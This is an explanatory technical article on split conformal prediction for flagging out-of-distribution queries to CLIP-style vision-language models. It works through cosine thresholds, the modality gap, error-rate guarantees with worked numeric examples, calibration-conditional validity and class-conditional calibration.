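# Conformal prediction for flagging out-of-distribution queries in vision-language models: error rates, trade-offs and behaviour under shift

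## What is an out-of-distribution query to a vision-language model?

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model that works on images and text together. One large family of these models scores how well a text fits an image. The best-known member is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Engineers use these scores to label photographs, search image collections and check captions, and medical researchers use them to look for signs of disease on chest X-rays. In all of these uses, a query is a text (a caption, a label or a question) together with an image.

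A query is out-of-distribution when it differs in kind or origin from the data used to build or tune the system. The model still returns a score for it, but the score may be worthless, so users would like a warning. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can provide this warning with a stated error rate. It compares the query's score with the scores of pairs known to match, and flags the query if its score is poor by comparison. How well this works depends on where the score comes from and on which of at least four meanings of "out-of-distribution" applies.

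### How CLIP scores a text against an image

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They started from a list of 500,000 search terms and included up to 20,000 pairs for each, so as to cover a wide range of visual subjects. CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the text encoder turns a text into an embedding of the same length (512 numbers in one of the smaller versions). It helps to picture an embedding as an arrow. The similarity of an image embedding x and a text embedding y is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

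cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is 1 − cos(x, y), so a larger distance means a worse fit.

Training runs on batches of 32,768 pairs. For each batch the procedure computes the cosine of every image with every text, then adjusts both encoders so that the cosines of the true pairs rise and those of the false pairings fall. More exactly, for each image i it tries to make this fraction as large as possible:

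exp(cos(xᵢ, yᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)/τ)

It does the same for each text against all the images. Training also adjusts the temperature τ, a small positive number; a smaller τ gives small differences in cosine similarity more weight. The fraction is large whenever the true text's cosine similarity is far enough above those of the other texts in the batch, regardless of their absolute values, and this causes much of the trouble with thresholds.

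The same comparison lets CLIP classify images with no further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user lists the possible classes and writes a caption for each, typically "A photo of a {label}." CLIP embeds the image and all the captions, then predicts the class whose caption has the highest cosine with the image. The fraction above, known as the softmax, gives each class a probability. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs, Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training examples.

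A vision-language model ranks some caption highest even when none fits the image, and the softmax probabilities still add up to 1. Suppose the captions name three birds but the photograph shows a tree, and the cosine similarities are 0.15 for the sparrow, 0.12 for the gull and 0.11 for the owl. At a temperature of 1/100, which *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives for the trained CLIP model, the sparrow caption gets a probability of 94%. A photograph of a real sparrow with similarities of 0.30, 0.27 and 0.26 would get the same 94%, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a tree that gets grouped with birds. The obvious check is the raw cosine similarity, 0.15 for the tree and 0.30 for the real sparrow, which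 softmax discards.

### Four kinds of out-of-distribution query

The simplest kind of out-of-distribution query is a caption that does not fit the image, such as "a man on a motorcycle" under a photograph of a man on a bicycle. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) tested CLIP on captions with one noun phrase swapped for a plausible but wrong one. Given the true and false captions for the same image, CLIP scored the true one higher in 87.2% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Detecting a false caption with a score threshold is harder, because each caption must be judged without another to compare it to.

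A caption can also be true but unlike anything in the training text. *Towards Reliable Zero Shot Classification in Self-Supervised Models with Conformal Prediction* (Kumar, Tuwani and colleagues, 2022), which proposed the conformal rule for CLIP-style models, raises this concern about chest X-rays. A radiologist writes "Cardiomegaly without superimposed acute cardiopulmonary process", while a layperson looking at the same film might write "the heart looks too big". A model trained only on radiologists' reports may handle the second sentence badly without giving the user any sign of it. The same problem occurs in a milder form with everyday photographs. Radford and colleagues noticed that single words were rare among CLIP's training texts, and putting the class name in a sentence improved accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (Lee,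 Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that CLIP-style detectors are robust to common image noise but highly sensitive to the phrasing of the prompt.

An image can also be out-of-distribution because its class is missing from the classifier's list. If the list includes "dog" but not "wolf", a photograph of a wolf is out-of-distribution, even though CLIP's training images very likely included plenty of wolves. Ming and colleagues explicitly define the boundary by the label list rather than the pre-training data. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a further split of the test images by how close they are in meaning to the known classes. For a classifier of ordinary objects, photographs of unlisted plants and animals count as near, and handwritten digits count as far. For a single query, the wolf photograph is the same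 kind of mismatch as the bicycle with the motorcycle caption, since no caption on the list fits it, but here adding "wolf" to the list solves the problem.

Finally, a query can show a familiar class in an unfamiliar style. A system tuned on photographs might receive a pencil sketch of a dog, or a hospital might buy a new X-ray machine whose films have a different contrast. The class is on the list and the caption is true, so the system should let the query through. Much of the detection literature leaves out this kind of query. Li and colleagues, for instance, define the task as detecting semantic shift, where the known and unknown labels do not overlap. Anyone calibrating a threshold still has to account for style, because an unfamiliar one may well lower the cosine similarity between an image and its true caption.

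Any of these causes can produce a low cosine similarity, but they call for different responses. The motorcycle caption should fail, as should "a photo of a dog" for the wolf, but the sketch should pass. Whether the layperson's sentence should pass is debatable. It is true, but Kumar and colleagues wanted it flagged because a user who relies on it may get a poor answer. They scored the wording separately, by its distance from the training captions, and used the cosine distance to measure how well the caption fits the image.

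### Why a raw cosine has no fixed meaning

The cosine can range from −1 to 1, but matching images and captions usually score well below 1. Hessel and colleagues, working with a small version of CLIP, never saw a negative value and generally saw values between about 0 and 0.4. They multiplied the cosine by 2.5 to spread it over a readable range. *Modest-Align* (2025) divides the cosine by the temperature and reports the average for paired images and texts in several public datasets. The average is 30.48 for COCO, a collection of photographs with human-written captions, and 28.80 for two collections of web captions. At CLIP's temperature of 1/100, these averages correspond to cosines of about 0.30 and 0.29, or angles of more than 70 degrees between the image and text vectors.

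The reason is that image embeddings occupy one region of the space and text embeddings another, which Liang and colleagues named the modality gap. On 5,000 COCO pairs, they measured a distance of 0.82 between the centre of the image embeddings and the centre of the text embeddings. All embeddings have length 1, so the squared distance between an image embedding and a text embedding is 2(1 − cos). Averaged over all matching pairs, this squared distance cannot be smaller than the squared distance between the two centres, which is 0.82² or about 0.67. The average matching cosine therefore cannot exceed 1 − 0.67/2, or about 0.66, however good the captions are. Observed values are lower because the embeddings also scatter around their centres.

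Researchers disagree about what causes the modality gap. Liang and colleagues attribute it partly to initialization. A neural network with random weights confines its outputs to a narrow cone, and two encoders with different random weights produce different cones, which training then fails to bring together. When the researchers shifted CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other, the training loss rose, at least at CLIP's low temperature. Fine-tuning at much higher temperatures shrank or closed the gap. When they trained a model that started with almost no gap (0.04), the gap grew to 0.75. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, attribute the gap to contrastive training itself, since a gap remained in their simulations after they removed the other suspected causes. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists more candidates, including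 insufficient training and biased training data. For setting a threshold, the cause matters less than the gap's persistence, and *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still treats the gap as a common trait of CLIP-style models.

Its size varies from model to model. Gambetti and Han (2026), in *Human-Grounded Calibration for Long-Text Image-Text Congruence in Vision-Language Models*, measured it on photographs with long descriptions. The squared distance between the centres was 0.66 for CLIP, 0.89 for SigLIP (a similar model with a different training loss) and 1.14 for LongCLIP (a variant that accepts longer texts). If the embeddings have length 1, the same arithmetic limits the average cosine for matching pairs to at most 0.67 for CLIP, 0.56 for SigLIP and 0.43 for LongCLIP. A cutoff of 0.5 would then be above LongCLIP's average for true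 descriptions. Despite the larger distances, LongCLIP picked the right description for an image slightly more often than CLIP did, and SigLIP clearly more often than CLIP.

So a cosine can rank captions well and still be inaccurate as an absolute score. Gambetti and Han checked this against human judgement for a fourth model, JinaCLIP. The raw cosines had a correlation of 0.92 with people's ratings of how well text and image agreed, but they differed from those ratings by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rescaling the cosine with a fitted two-parameter curve cut the error to 0.08. The test had only 25 image-text pairs, and the researchers call it exploratory.

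Encoders that compare text with text vary in the same way, but more widely. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026), a threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the test pairs with one encoder and 84.5% of the same pairs with another. Cosine values also vary with the query within a single model. *CLIPping the Limits* (2024), which used CLIP to search driving images, reports that the range of cosine distances differed between search words such as "road" and "sky" that fit many of the images, and concludes that no fixed threshold can work.

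A threshold therefore has to come from data for the particular model and kind of query. The usual method is to compute the cosine distance for each pair in a calibration set, a collection of matching pairs held out from training. Split conformal prediction is a rule for choosing a threshold from those distances. The system then admits a query if its distance is at or below the threshold and rejects it otherwise.

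### Counting right and wrong admissions

Every decision has one of four outcomes. "Positive" here means that the query matches and should be admitted, as is conventional in the literature on CLIP-based detection.

| | Admitted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, in-distribution query | true positive | false negative |
| Non-matching or out-of-distribution query | false positive | true negative |

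The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of the top row that the system admits, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the same share for the bottom row. If 950 of 1,000 matching queries pass and 400 of 2,000 non-matching ones pass, the TPR is 95% and the FPR is 20%. Loosening the threshold raises both rates, so an FPR means little without its TPR. Researchers commonly report FPR95, the FPR at the threshold that admits 95% of in-distribution inputs. The FPR95 in this example is 20%.

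AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds by plotting the TPR against the FPR and measuring the area under the curve. It equals the probability that a random matching query has a smaller distance than a random non-matching one (counting ties as half), so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. A detector can have a high AUROC and still accept many unknown images. With 100 ImageNet classes as the known ones, Ming and colleagues obtained an average AUROC of 94.5% from a CLIP-based score, but an FPR95 of 32.6%, meaning that the detector accepted about a third of the unknown images. Doubling every distance also leaves AUROC unchanged, so it cannot show whether a given threshold achieves the rate its user asked for.

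Some statistical papers reverse these labels. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) treat outliers as the positive class, as a medical test treats disease. Their false positive is an in-distribution input flagged by mistake, so their FPR is 1 minus the TPR in the table above. Their "FPR at 95% TPR" also differs from FPR95, because it is the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers.

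Conformal prediction's guarantee applies only to the top row of the table. The user picks an error level, α, which is the share of matching queries they are willing to have wrongly rejected, and the method aims for a TPR of at least 1 − α. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the calibration scores and the test score have the same joint distribution in any order. Cards drawn from a well-shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, since drawing an ace first makes a second ace less likely. Exchangeability is therefore a weaker condition than the more familiar one that all data are independent draws from one distribution, as Novello and colleagues point out.

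False captions do not have to be exchangeable with the calibration pairs, because the threshold is meant to detect that difference. Problems can arise when true captions are not exchangeable with the calibration pairs. For example, radiologists may have written the calibration captions while laypeople write the queries, or the calibration images may be photographs while the query images are sketches. The distances between true captions and their images may then be larger than in the calibration set. If they are, the system rejects more correctly captioned queries than the user chose to allow.

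## How does split conformal prediction turn a cosine distance into an admission rule?

Split conformal prediction sets its threshold by ranking the cosine distances of the calibration pairs. It is called "split" because it uses separate data to train the model and to choose the threshold. The method assumes nothing about how the distances are distributed or how good the model is. If the model is poor, the method still rejects no more than the chosen share of matching queries, but the threshold may be so loose that most false captions pass too.

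### The procedure

The user starts by choosing the error level α. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a general version of the method for detecting outliers. For a CLIP-style model it has five steps:

1. Freeze the model. Both encoders, the image preprocessing and the wording of any caption template stay the same from here on.
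2. Collect n matching pairs that played no part in training, and compute the distance s = 1 − cos(image, text) for each.
3. Sort the n distances from smallest to largest.
4. Compute k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The k-th smallest distance is the threshold, q. If k is larger than n, the threshold is infinite.
5. Compute s for each new query in the same way. Reject the query if s is larger than q, and admit it otherwise.

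The distance in step 2 is a nonconformity score, a number that increases as an input becomes less similar to the calibration data. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) show in their textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the guarantee holds for any such score, but they call the choice of score the most important decision in practice.

The calibration pairs must be new to the model because training pulls the embeddings of the training pairs together. If those pairs were reused for calibration, their distances would be smaller than those of fresh matching pairs, so the threshold would be too low and the rule would reject too many good queries. Kumar and colleagues guarded against this by splitting their chest X-rays by patient, so that no patient's films appeared in both the training and the calibration data. The threshold also tends to be too low if an engineer tries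 ten caption templates on the calibration pairs, keeps the one with the smallest distances and then sets the threshold from the same pairs.

The training data do not have to resemble the calibration data, because once the encoders are frozen, the distance is a fixed function of an image and a text. A hospital could take a model trained on web photographs and calibrate it on X-rays paired with their reports. The guarantee would then apply to queries like those pairs, and "out-of-distribution" would mean unlike the hospital's calibration set.

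### An example with 19 distances

Suppose the calibration set has only 19 matching pairs, with these invented distances in sorted order:

0.61, 0.63, 0.64, 0.65, 0.66, 0.67, 0.68, 0.69, 0.70, 0.71, 0.72, 0.73, 0.74, 0.75, 0.76, 0.77, 0.79, 0.81, 0.84

At α = 0.10, k is 20 × 0.90 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest distance, 0.81. At α = 0.05, k is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest distance, 0.84. At α = 0.01, k is 20 × 0.99 = 19.8, rounded up to 20. There are only 19 distances, so the threshold is infinite and the rule admits everything.

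Three example queries pair the caption "a photo of a sparrow" with different images. The real sparrow and the tree have the same cosines as before, 0.30 and 0.15, and a pencil sketch of a sparrow has an invented cosine of 0.18.

| Image | Distance | α = 0.10 (q = 0.81) | α = 0.05 (q = 0.84) | α = 0.01 (q infinite) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a sparrow | 0.70 | admit | admit | admit |
| Sketch of a sparrow | 0.82 | reject | admit | admit |
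| Photograph of a tree | 0.85 | reject | reject | admit |

All three decisions in the middle column happen to be correct. At α = 0.10 the rule rejects the sketch, even though its caption is true, and at α = 0.01 it wrongly admits the tree.

### Why the rule keeps to the error level

The proof assumes that a matching query's distance is exchangeable with the n calibration distances. Every ordering of the n + 1 distances is then equally likely, so if no two are equal, the query's distance has the same chance of landing in each of the n + 1 places in the sorted list.

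The rule rejects the query only if its distance is larger than the k-th smallest calibration distance. At least k calibration distances are then below it, which puts the query in place k + 1 or later. There are n + 1 − k such places, so the probability of rejection is

(n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The inequality holds because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). In the example, at α = 0.10, the rule rejects a matching query if it ranks 19th or 20th out of 20, which happens with a probability of exactly 10%. At α = 0.05, it rejects the query only if it ranks 20th, which happens with a probability of 5%.

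Tied distances cannot push the error above α. Breaking ties at random would make the query's rank uniform again. A rejected query's distance is strictly larger than k of the calibration distances, so its rank is at least k + 1 however the ties are broken, and the chance of rejection is still at most (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1). Queries exactly at the threshold pass, so ties tend to make the rule slightly more lenient.

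Without ties, rounding k up puts the true rejection rate below α by less than 1/(n + 1). With 5,000 calibration pairs and α = 0.05, k is 4,751 and the rate is 250/5,001, or 4.999%.

The extra 1 in n + 1 counts the query itself. Without it, the threshold for α = 0.01 would be the ordinary 99th percentile of the 19 distances, which is the largest, 0.84. A new matching query has a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest of the twenty distances, so this threshold would reject 5% of matching queries, five times what the user asked for. The error shrinks as the calibration set grows. With 100 pairs and α = 0.10, the uncorrected threshold is the 90th smallest distance, which rejects 11/101, or 10.9%, of matching queries. The correct threshold is the 91st smallest, which rejects 9.9%.

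These probabilities are averages over random draws of both the calibration set and the query, so the threshold from one particular set of 19 pairs can reject a larger or smaller share of queries than average.

### The same rule as a p-value

The rule can also attach a number to each query, so that the user does not have to fix α beforehand. The conformal p-value of a query with distance s is

p = (1 + number of calibration distances ≥ s) / (n + 1)

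The conformal p-value is the share of the n + 1 distances (the n calibration distances plus the query's own) that are at least as large as the query's. A small p-value suggests that the query is an outlier. In the example, the photograph of the sparrow has a distance of 0.70, and 11 of the 19 calibration distances are at least that large, so p = (11 + 1)/20 = 0.60. The sketch has a distance of 0.82, which only one calibration distance reaches, so p = 2/20 = 0.10. No calibration distance reaches the tree's 0.85, so p = 1/20 = 0.05.

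Rejecting a query when p ≤ α is the same as rejecting it when its distance s exceeds the threshold. If m calibration distances are strictly below s, the other n − m are at least s, so p = (n + 1 − m)/(n + 1). Then p ≤ α exactly when m ≥ (n + 1)(1 − α), which means m ≥ k because m is a whole number. This holds exactly when the k-th smallest calibration distance is below s, which is the condition for rejection in step 5.

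The procedure must reject a query when its p-value is less than or equal to α. Angelopoulos and Bates describe rejected points as having a p-value less than α, which is slightly too strict a condition for rejection. In the sketch, p = 0.10 and the distance is above the threshold at α = 0.10, so the procedure rejects the query, but a test for p < 0.10 would admit it.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, restate the rank argument in these terms. If the scores have a continuous distribution, which rules out ties, the p-value of an in-distribution input is equally likely to be 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1) and so on up to 1. If ties occur, small p-values are no more common than that, so a matching query gets p ≤ 0.05 at most 5% of the time. The tree's p-value of 0.05 means that a distance as large as 0.85 would be rare for a matching query. It does not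 mean that the caption has a 5% chance of being true, because that chance also depends on how many of the incoming queries are false and what their distances look like.

A p-value has the same meaning for every model, unlike a raw cosine distance, because p = 0.10 always marks the same position among the matching pairs. Novello and colleagues recommend p-values for out-of-distribution detection partly for this reason.

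The direction of the inequality depends on whether a large score marks an outlier, and papers differ on this. Bates and colleagues use scores that are small for outliers, so their formula counts the calibration scores that are less than or equal to the test score. This works for a cosine similarity, but a cosine distance needs the inequality reversed. Novello and colleagues copy the original inequality although their own score is large for outliers. Taken literally, their formula gives the clearest outliers p-values near 1, but a second formula in the same paper has the right direction. Kumar and colleagues write that a caption is an outlier if its score lies below the α quantile, which for a distance would flag the best fits. Their results are consistent with flagging large distances instead, since the rule admitted a larger share of matching than of non-matching queries in every setting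 they tested.

A programmer might not notice this mistake from the error rate on matching queries. With the 19 distances and α = 0.10, a reversed rule would reject any query whose distance is below the second smallest, 0.63. A matching query is as likely to rank in the lowest two places as in the highest two, so the reversed rule would also reject 10% of matching queries, the target rate, while admitting the tree. Testing the rule on a few deliberately false captions would expose the error.

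### How many calibration pairs the rule needs

The threshold is finite only if k is no larger than n. That requires (n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, which rearranges to

n ≥ 1/α − 1

The p-value formula gives the same limit. The smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so the rule can reject a query only if 1/(n + 1) is at or below α. This requires at least 9 pairs for α = 0.10, 19 for α = 0.05, 99 for α = 0.01 and 999 for α = 0.001. With fewer pairs, the guarantee still holds, but only because the rule admits every query. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the same convention in their definition, setting the threshold to infinity when the calibration set is too small.

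At the minimum calibration set size, the threshold is the largest calibration distance, so one bad pair can make it too high. If someone had attached the wrong caption to the worst-fitting of the 19 images, and its distance were 0.95 instead of 0.84, the threshold at α = 0.05 would rise to 0.95 and the tree would pass. At α = 0.10, the threshold is the 18th smallest distance, which would stay at 0.81. Captions gathered from the web often include some that do not describe their image, so a calibration set for a small α should be well above the minimum size, and its worst-fitting pairs are worth checking by hand.

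Kumar and colleagues used 5,000 calibration scores in each run and set α as low as 0.001. At that level k is 4,996, so the threshold in the procedure above would be the fifth largest distance. The guarantee holds with 5,000 scores, but the five pairs with the largest distances determine the cutoff.

Angelopoulos and Bates describe a version of the method that calibrates a separate threshold for each class, so each class needs its own minimum number of calibration images. At α = 0.01, the 1,000 classes of ImageNet need at least 99 labelled images each, or at least 99,000 in total.

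### Testing one query or choosing among labels

Conformal prediction is better known for producing prediction sets. The user has an image and a list of possible labels, and the method returns every label whose caption is close enough:

C(image) = {label : s(image, label) ≤ q}

Coverage is the probability that the set includes the true label, and it is guaranteed to be at least 1 − α. The rank proof for a single query also applies here, because the true label is in the set exactly when the admission rule would admit the true caption. If the system embeds labels as "A photo of a {label}", the calibration captions should follow the same template, because free descriptions of the same images may well have different distances.

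The three bird captions show the practical difference. For the real sparrow, the cosines 0.30, 0.27 and 0.26 give distances of 0.70 for "sparrow", 0.73 for "gull" and 0.74 for "owl". All three are below the threshold of 0.81, so the prediction set contains all three labels. The set satisfies the guarantee because it includes the true label, and the user can see from its size that the model has not narrowed the image to one bird. If a user submits only the gull caption, the rule admits the query even though the caption is false, and the user sees no sign of the ambiguity.

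For the tree, the three distances are 0.85, 0.88 and 0.89, and the prediction set is empty. The coverage guarantee does not apply, because the tree's true label is not on the list, but an empty set is still a useful flag for such an image. When the true label is on the list, the set can be empty only if the method has excluded that label, which happens with probability at most α. Empty sets are often much rarer than that, since a false label such as "gull" can remain in the set. An engineer who wants a false-rejection rate closer to α can instead calibrate the smallest distance between an image and any caption on the list, and reject an image when that distance is too large. With either score, accepting an image does not prove that it belongs to a listed class, since a photograph of a wolf may easily be close enough to "dog".

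The two uses can also favour different scores. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the negative of the model's estimated probability as a common score for classification. With softmax probabilities, that score would put the sparrow label well ahead of the gull and the owl, and the set for the real sparrow could shrink to one label. But the tree has the same softmax probabilities as the real sparrow, so it would get the same set and would no longer be flagged.

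### Where the method comes from

Conformal prediction began with classification. In *Learning by Transduction*, which dates from 1998, Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (2013) wanted to attach a measure of confidence to the predicted class of a single new example. Gammerman had raised the problem in a 1996 lecture, now available as *Machine Learning* (2025), where he complained that ordinary learning gave a black-and-white picture with no grey area.

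The 1998 method tries both possible labels on the new example. For each label, it fits a support-vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends on a small number of the data points, called support vectors. If labelling a handwritten digit as a 7 makes it a support vector, and only 5% of all the points are support vectors, the method can reject that label with 95% confidence. This is because, if 7 were the true label, the new digit would be no more likely than any other point to be a support vector, so the chance of this happening would be 5%. The rank proof uses the same reasoning, but with a position at the end of a list instead of membership of a small group. In a test on telling 2s from 7s, with 800 training digits and 100 test digits, the method made five errors and left one case undecided, while an ordinary support-vector machine made one error. Gammerman and colleagues concluded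 that it was better to keep the ordinary prediction and use their method to measure the confidence in it. Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk introduced the version with p-values in 1999.

Refitting the model for every candidate label of every new example is slow even for small classifiers. For CLIP, it would mean training on 400 million pairs each time a query arrived. Split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and colleagues credit to Papadopoulos and colleagues (2002), avoids this by training the model once and setting the threshold on separate data. That data can't be used for training, but this hardly matters to someone who downloads a trained model and supplies their own calibration pairs.

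Novello and colleagues trace the use of conformal prediction for anomaly detection to work by Vovk and colleagues in 2003, followed by Laxhammar and Falkman in 2011.

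## What does the chosen error rate guarantee?

If a user sets α to 0.05, the rule flags at most 5% of matching queries on average, provided that those queries are exchangeable with the calibration pairs. This guarantee is marginal, meaning that it averages over the random choice of calibration set, image and caption. The rate can therefore be higher for a particular calibration set or class of images. The guarantee also applies to each query separately, so it does not limit the share of flagged queries that were flagged by mistake.

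### The rate depends on the calibration set

The earlier example with 19 distances shows how large the difference can be. At α = 0.05 the threshold is the largest of the 19. If none of the 19 calibration pairs is among the 10% of matching queries with the largest distances, the threshold lies below that top tenth, and the rule rejects more than 10% of matching queries. The chance of this is 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%, so about one user in seven would get at least double the rejection rate they asked for. By the same reasoning, 38% of users (0.95¹⁹) would get a rate above 5%. The others get a lower rate, and the average over all users is 5%.

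This argument extends to any n and k. Replace each distance by the share of matching queries whose distance is smaller. If the distances are continuous, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the model or the score. The threshold then corresponds to the k-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, which is known to follow a Beta distribution, a two-parameter family of distributions on that interval. The rejection rate is 1 minus this number, so

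rejection rate ~ Beta(n + 1 − k, k)

Its mean is r = (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), the figure from the rank proof, and its variance is r(1 − r)/(n + 2). If some distances are tied, the rates are the same or lower. At α = 0.05 the formula gives the following results:

| Calibration pairs | Distribution of the rejection rate | Mean | Standard deviation | Range for the middle 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
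| 19 | Beta(1, 19) | 5.0% | 4.8 points | 0.1% to 17.6% |
| 100 | Beta(5, 96) | 5.0% | 2.1 points | 1.6% to 9.9% |
| 5,000 | Beta(250, 4751) | 5.0% | 0.3 points | 4.4% to 5.6% |

A smaller α needs more calibration data for the same relative precision. Bates and colleagues note that the error rate's spread relative to its mean is roughly proportional to 1/√(nα), so precision depends on how many calibration pairs lie at or beyond the threshold. With 1,600 calibration points, they note, an error rate above 12% is very unlikely at α = 0.10, but one above 1.5% is still quite possible at α = 0.01. Kumar and colleagues' strictest setting, 5,000 scores at α = 0.001, gives a Beta(5, 4996) distribution for the error rate, with a mean of 0.1% and a standard deviation of 0.045 percentage points. Relative to the mean, this is about as imprecise as using 100 pairs at α = 0.05.

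Novello and colleagues checked the formula on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. They divided its roughly 530,000 extra images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000. With each set, they calibrated the rule at a level of 0.1 and measured the fraction of the remaining 520,000 or so images that it flagged. In theory, these rates follow a Beta(1000, 9001) distribution, which has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The Beta distribution they fitted to the 53 measured rates had very close to the same parameters. All the images came from the same collection, so the experiment confirms the size of the chance variation but does not test behaviour under shift.

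A real user has one calibration set and can't tell whether it is a lucky one. They could measure the rejection rate on fresh matching pairs, but it would usually be better to add those pairs to the calibration set.

The Beta formula also needs a stronger assumption than the average guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that the data must be independent draws from one distribution, not just exchangeable. Shuffled cards, for example, are exchangeable but not independent. Suppose we shuffle cards numbered 1 to 20, deal 19 of them as the calibration set and use the highest as the threshold. The last card exceeds the threshold in 5% of shuffles, which matches the average guarantee. But the 19 dealt cards determine the last one, so for any given calibration set the chance is either 0 or 100%.

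### A guarantee for the set at hand

A user who needs assurance about their own calibration set can specify a second number, δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of that set, the rule will then reject at most a share α of future matching queries. This guarantee is called calibration-conditional validity.

If the user fixes α in advance, raising the threshold can keep the rejection rate from exceeding α for all but a share δ of calibration sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues do this by running the ordinary procedure at a smaller error level, chosen from the Beta distribution. For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.10, with 100 pairs, the threshold moves from the fifth-largest distance to the second-largest, and the average rejection rate drops from 5% to 2%. With 5,000 pairs, it moves from the 250th-largest to the 230th-largest, and the average rate drops only to 4.6%. The smallest calibration set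 that gives a finite threshold grows from 19 pairs to 45, because 0.95ⁿ must be no more than 0.10.

Bates and colleagues raise the ordinary conformal p-values so that they are valid at every α at once, which lets a user choose the level after seeing the results. Their method uses a list of bounds b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ, chosen so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the i-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1 is at most bᵢ for every i simultaneously. A query with an ordinary p-value of i/(n + 1) gets bᵢ instead. The share of matching queries with an ordinary p-value of i/(n + 1) or less has the same distribution as the i-th smallest of those random numbers. So if all the bounds hold, at most a share bᵢ of matching queries can get an adjusted p-value of bᵢ or less.

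With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.10, one version of the method, based on an inequality due to Simes, raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038, so a query that the ordinary rule would reject at α = 0.03 passes. It raises the smallest possible p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046. These adjustments reduce power, the share of true outliers that a test detects, by an amount that depends on the list of bounds. The Simes version keeps the smallest p-values small, but when the user tests a single query, its effective level stays at or below about three quarters of α however large the calibration set is. Bates and colleagues prefer a version that finds its bounds by simulation, and its effective level approaches α as the set grows.

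Benchmark results for detectors have the same weakness as thresholds, because researchers estimate both from a limited sample of in-distribution images. Novello and colleagues therefore apply the adjustment to the metrics as well. Their FPR is the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged. The conformal FPR replaces the measured value at each threshold with an upper bound and, with probability 1 − δ, these bounds hold at all thresholds simultaneously. The conformal AUROC is the area under the usual ROC curve when it is drawn with these bounds.

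Recomputing the results of 18 detection scores on OpenOOD, a benchmark for image classifiers, with δ = 0.01 lowered AUROC by between 0.8 and 2.0 percentage points. For example, the AUROC of a score based on the nearest training image fell from 90.7% to 89.7% for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and tested against similar unknown images. Its FPR at the threshold that catches 95% of outliers rose from 34.5% to 36.7%, and the FPR of most other scores rose by 2 or 3 points.

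Novello and colleagues consider the AUROC corrections significant because new detection methods are often reported to beat the previous best by a fraction of a point. In one comparison, the two best scores were 0.04 points apart, while the correction lowered each by 0.9 points. The order of the two scores still carries some information, because both were measured on the same images and an unusually easy sample would tend to raise both. The correction accounts only for the limited sample of in-distribution images, although the sample of outliers is limited too.

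The correction grows quickly as data become scarce. On hepatitis records from ADBench, a collection of anomaly-detection datasets, many of them small, correcting with δ = 0.05 lowered one common detector's AUROC from 0.70 to 0.54. A detector that appears useful might therefore be little better than guessing, which gives an AUROC of 0.5.

### The rate can differ between classes

Even with a perfectly typical calibration set, the 5% is an average over all kinds of matching queries. Suppose 90% of the queries to a bird classifier show sparrows and 10% show owls. If the rule rejects 2% of the true sparrow captions and 32% of the true owl captions, the overall rate is 5% and the guarantee holds, but the system would be of little use to an owl researcher.

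Class-conditional calibration solves this by setting a separate threshold for each class. The user sorts the calibration pairs by their true label and applies the usual procedure within each group, with that group's own n. A query captioned "a photo of an owl" then has to pass the owl threshold. For a prediction set, each candidate label is compared with the threshold for that label. The guarantee becomes

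P(reject the true caption | true label is y) ≤ α for every class y

The proof applies the same rank argument to a single class, because if all the data are exchangeable, the pairs in that class are too.

Classes are one way to form groups, but Mondrian conformal prediction allows any fixed rule that assigns each image-text pair to one of a limited number of groups. A hospital could group its X-rays by machine, or its captions by whether a radiologist or a layperson wrote them. Free-form captions have no class labels, so some grouping of this kind is the only option for them. The user has to choose the groups without looking at the calibration distances, because otherwise the thresholds would partly reflect chance variation in the calibration sample.

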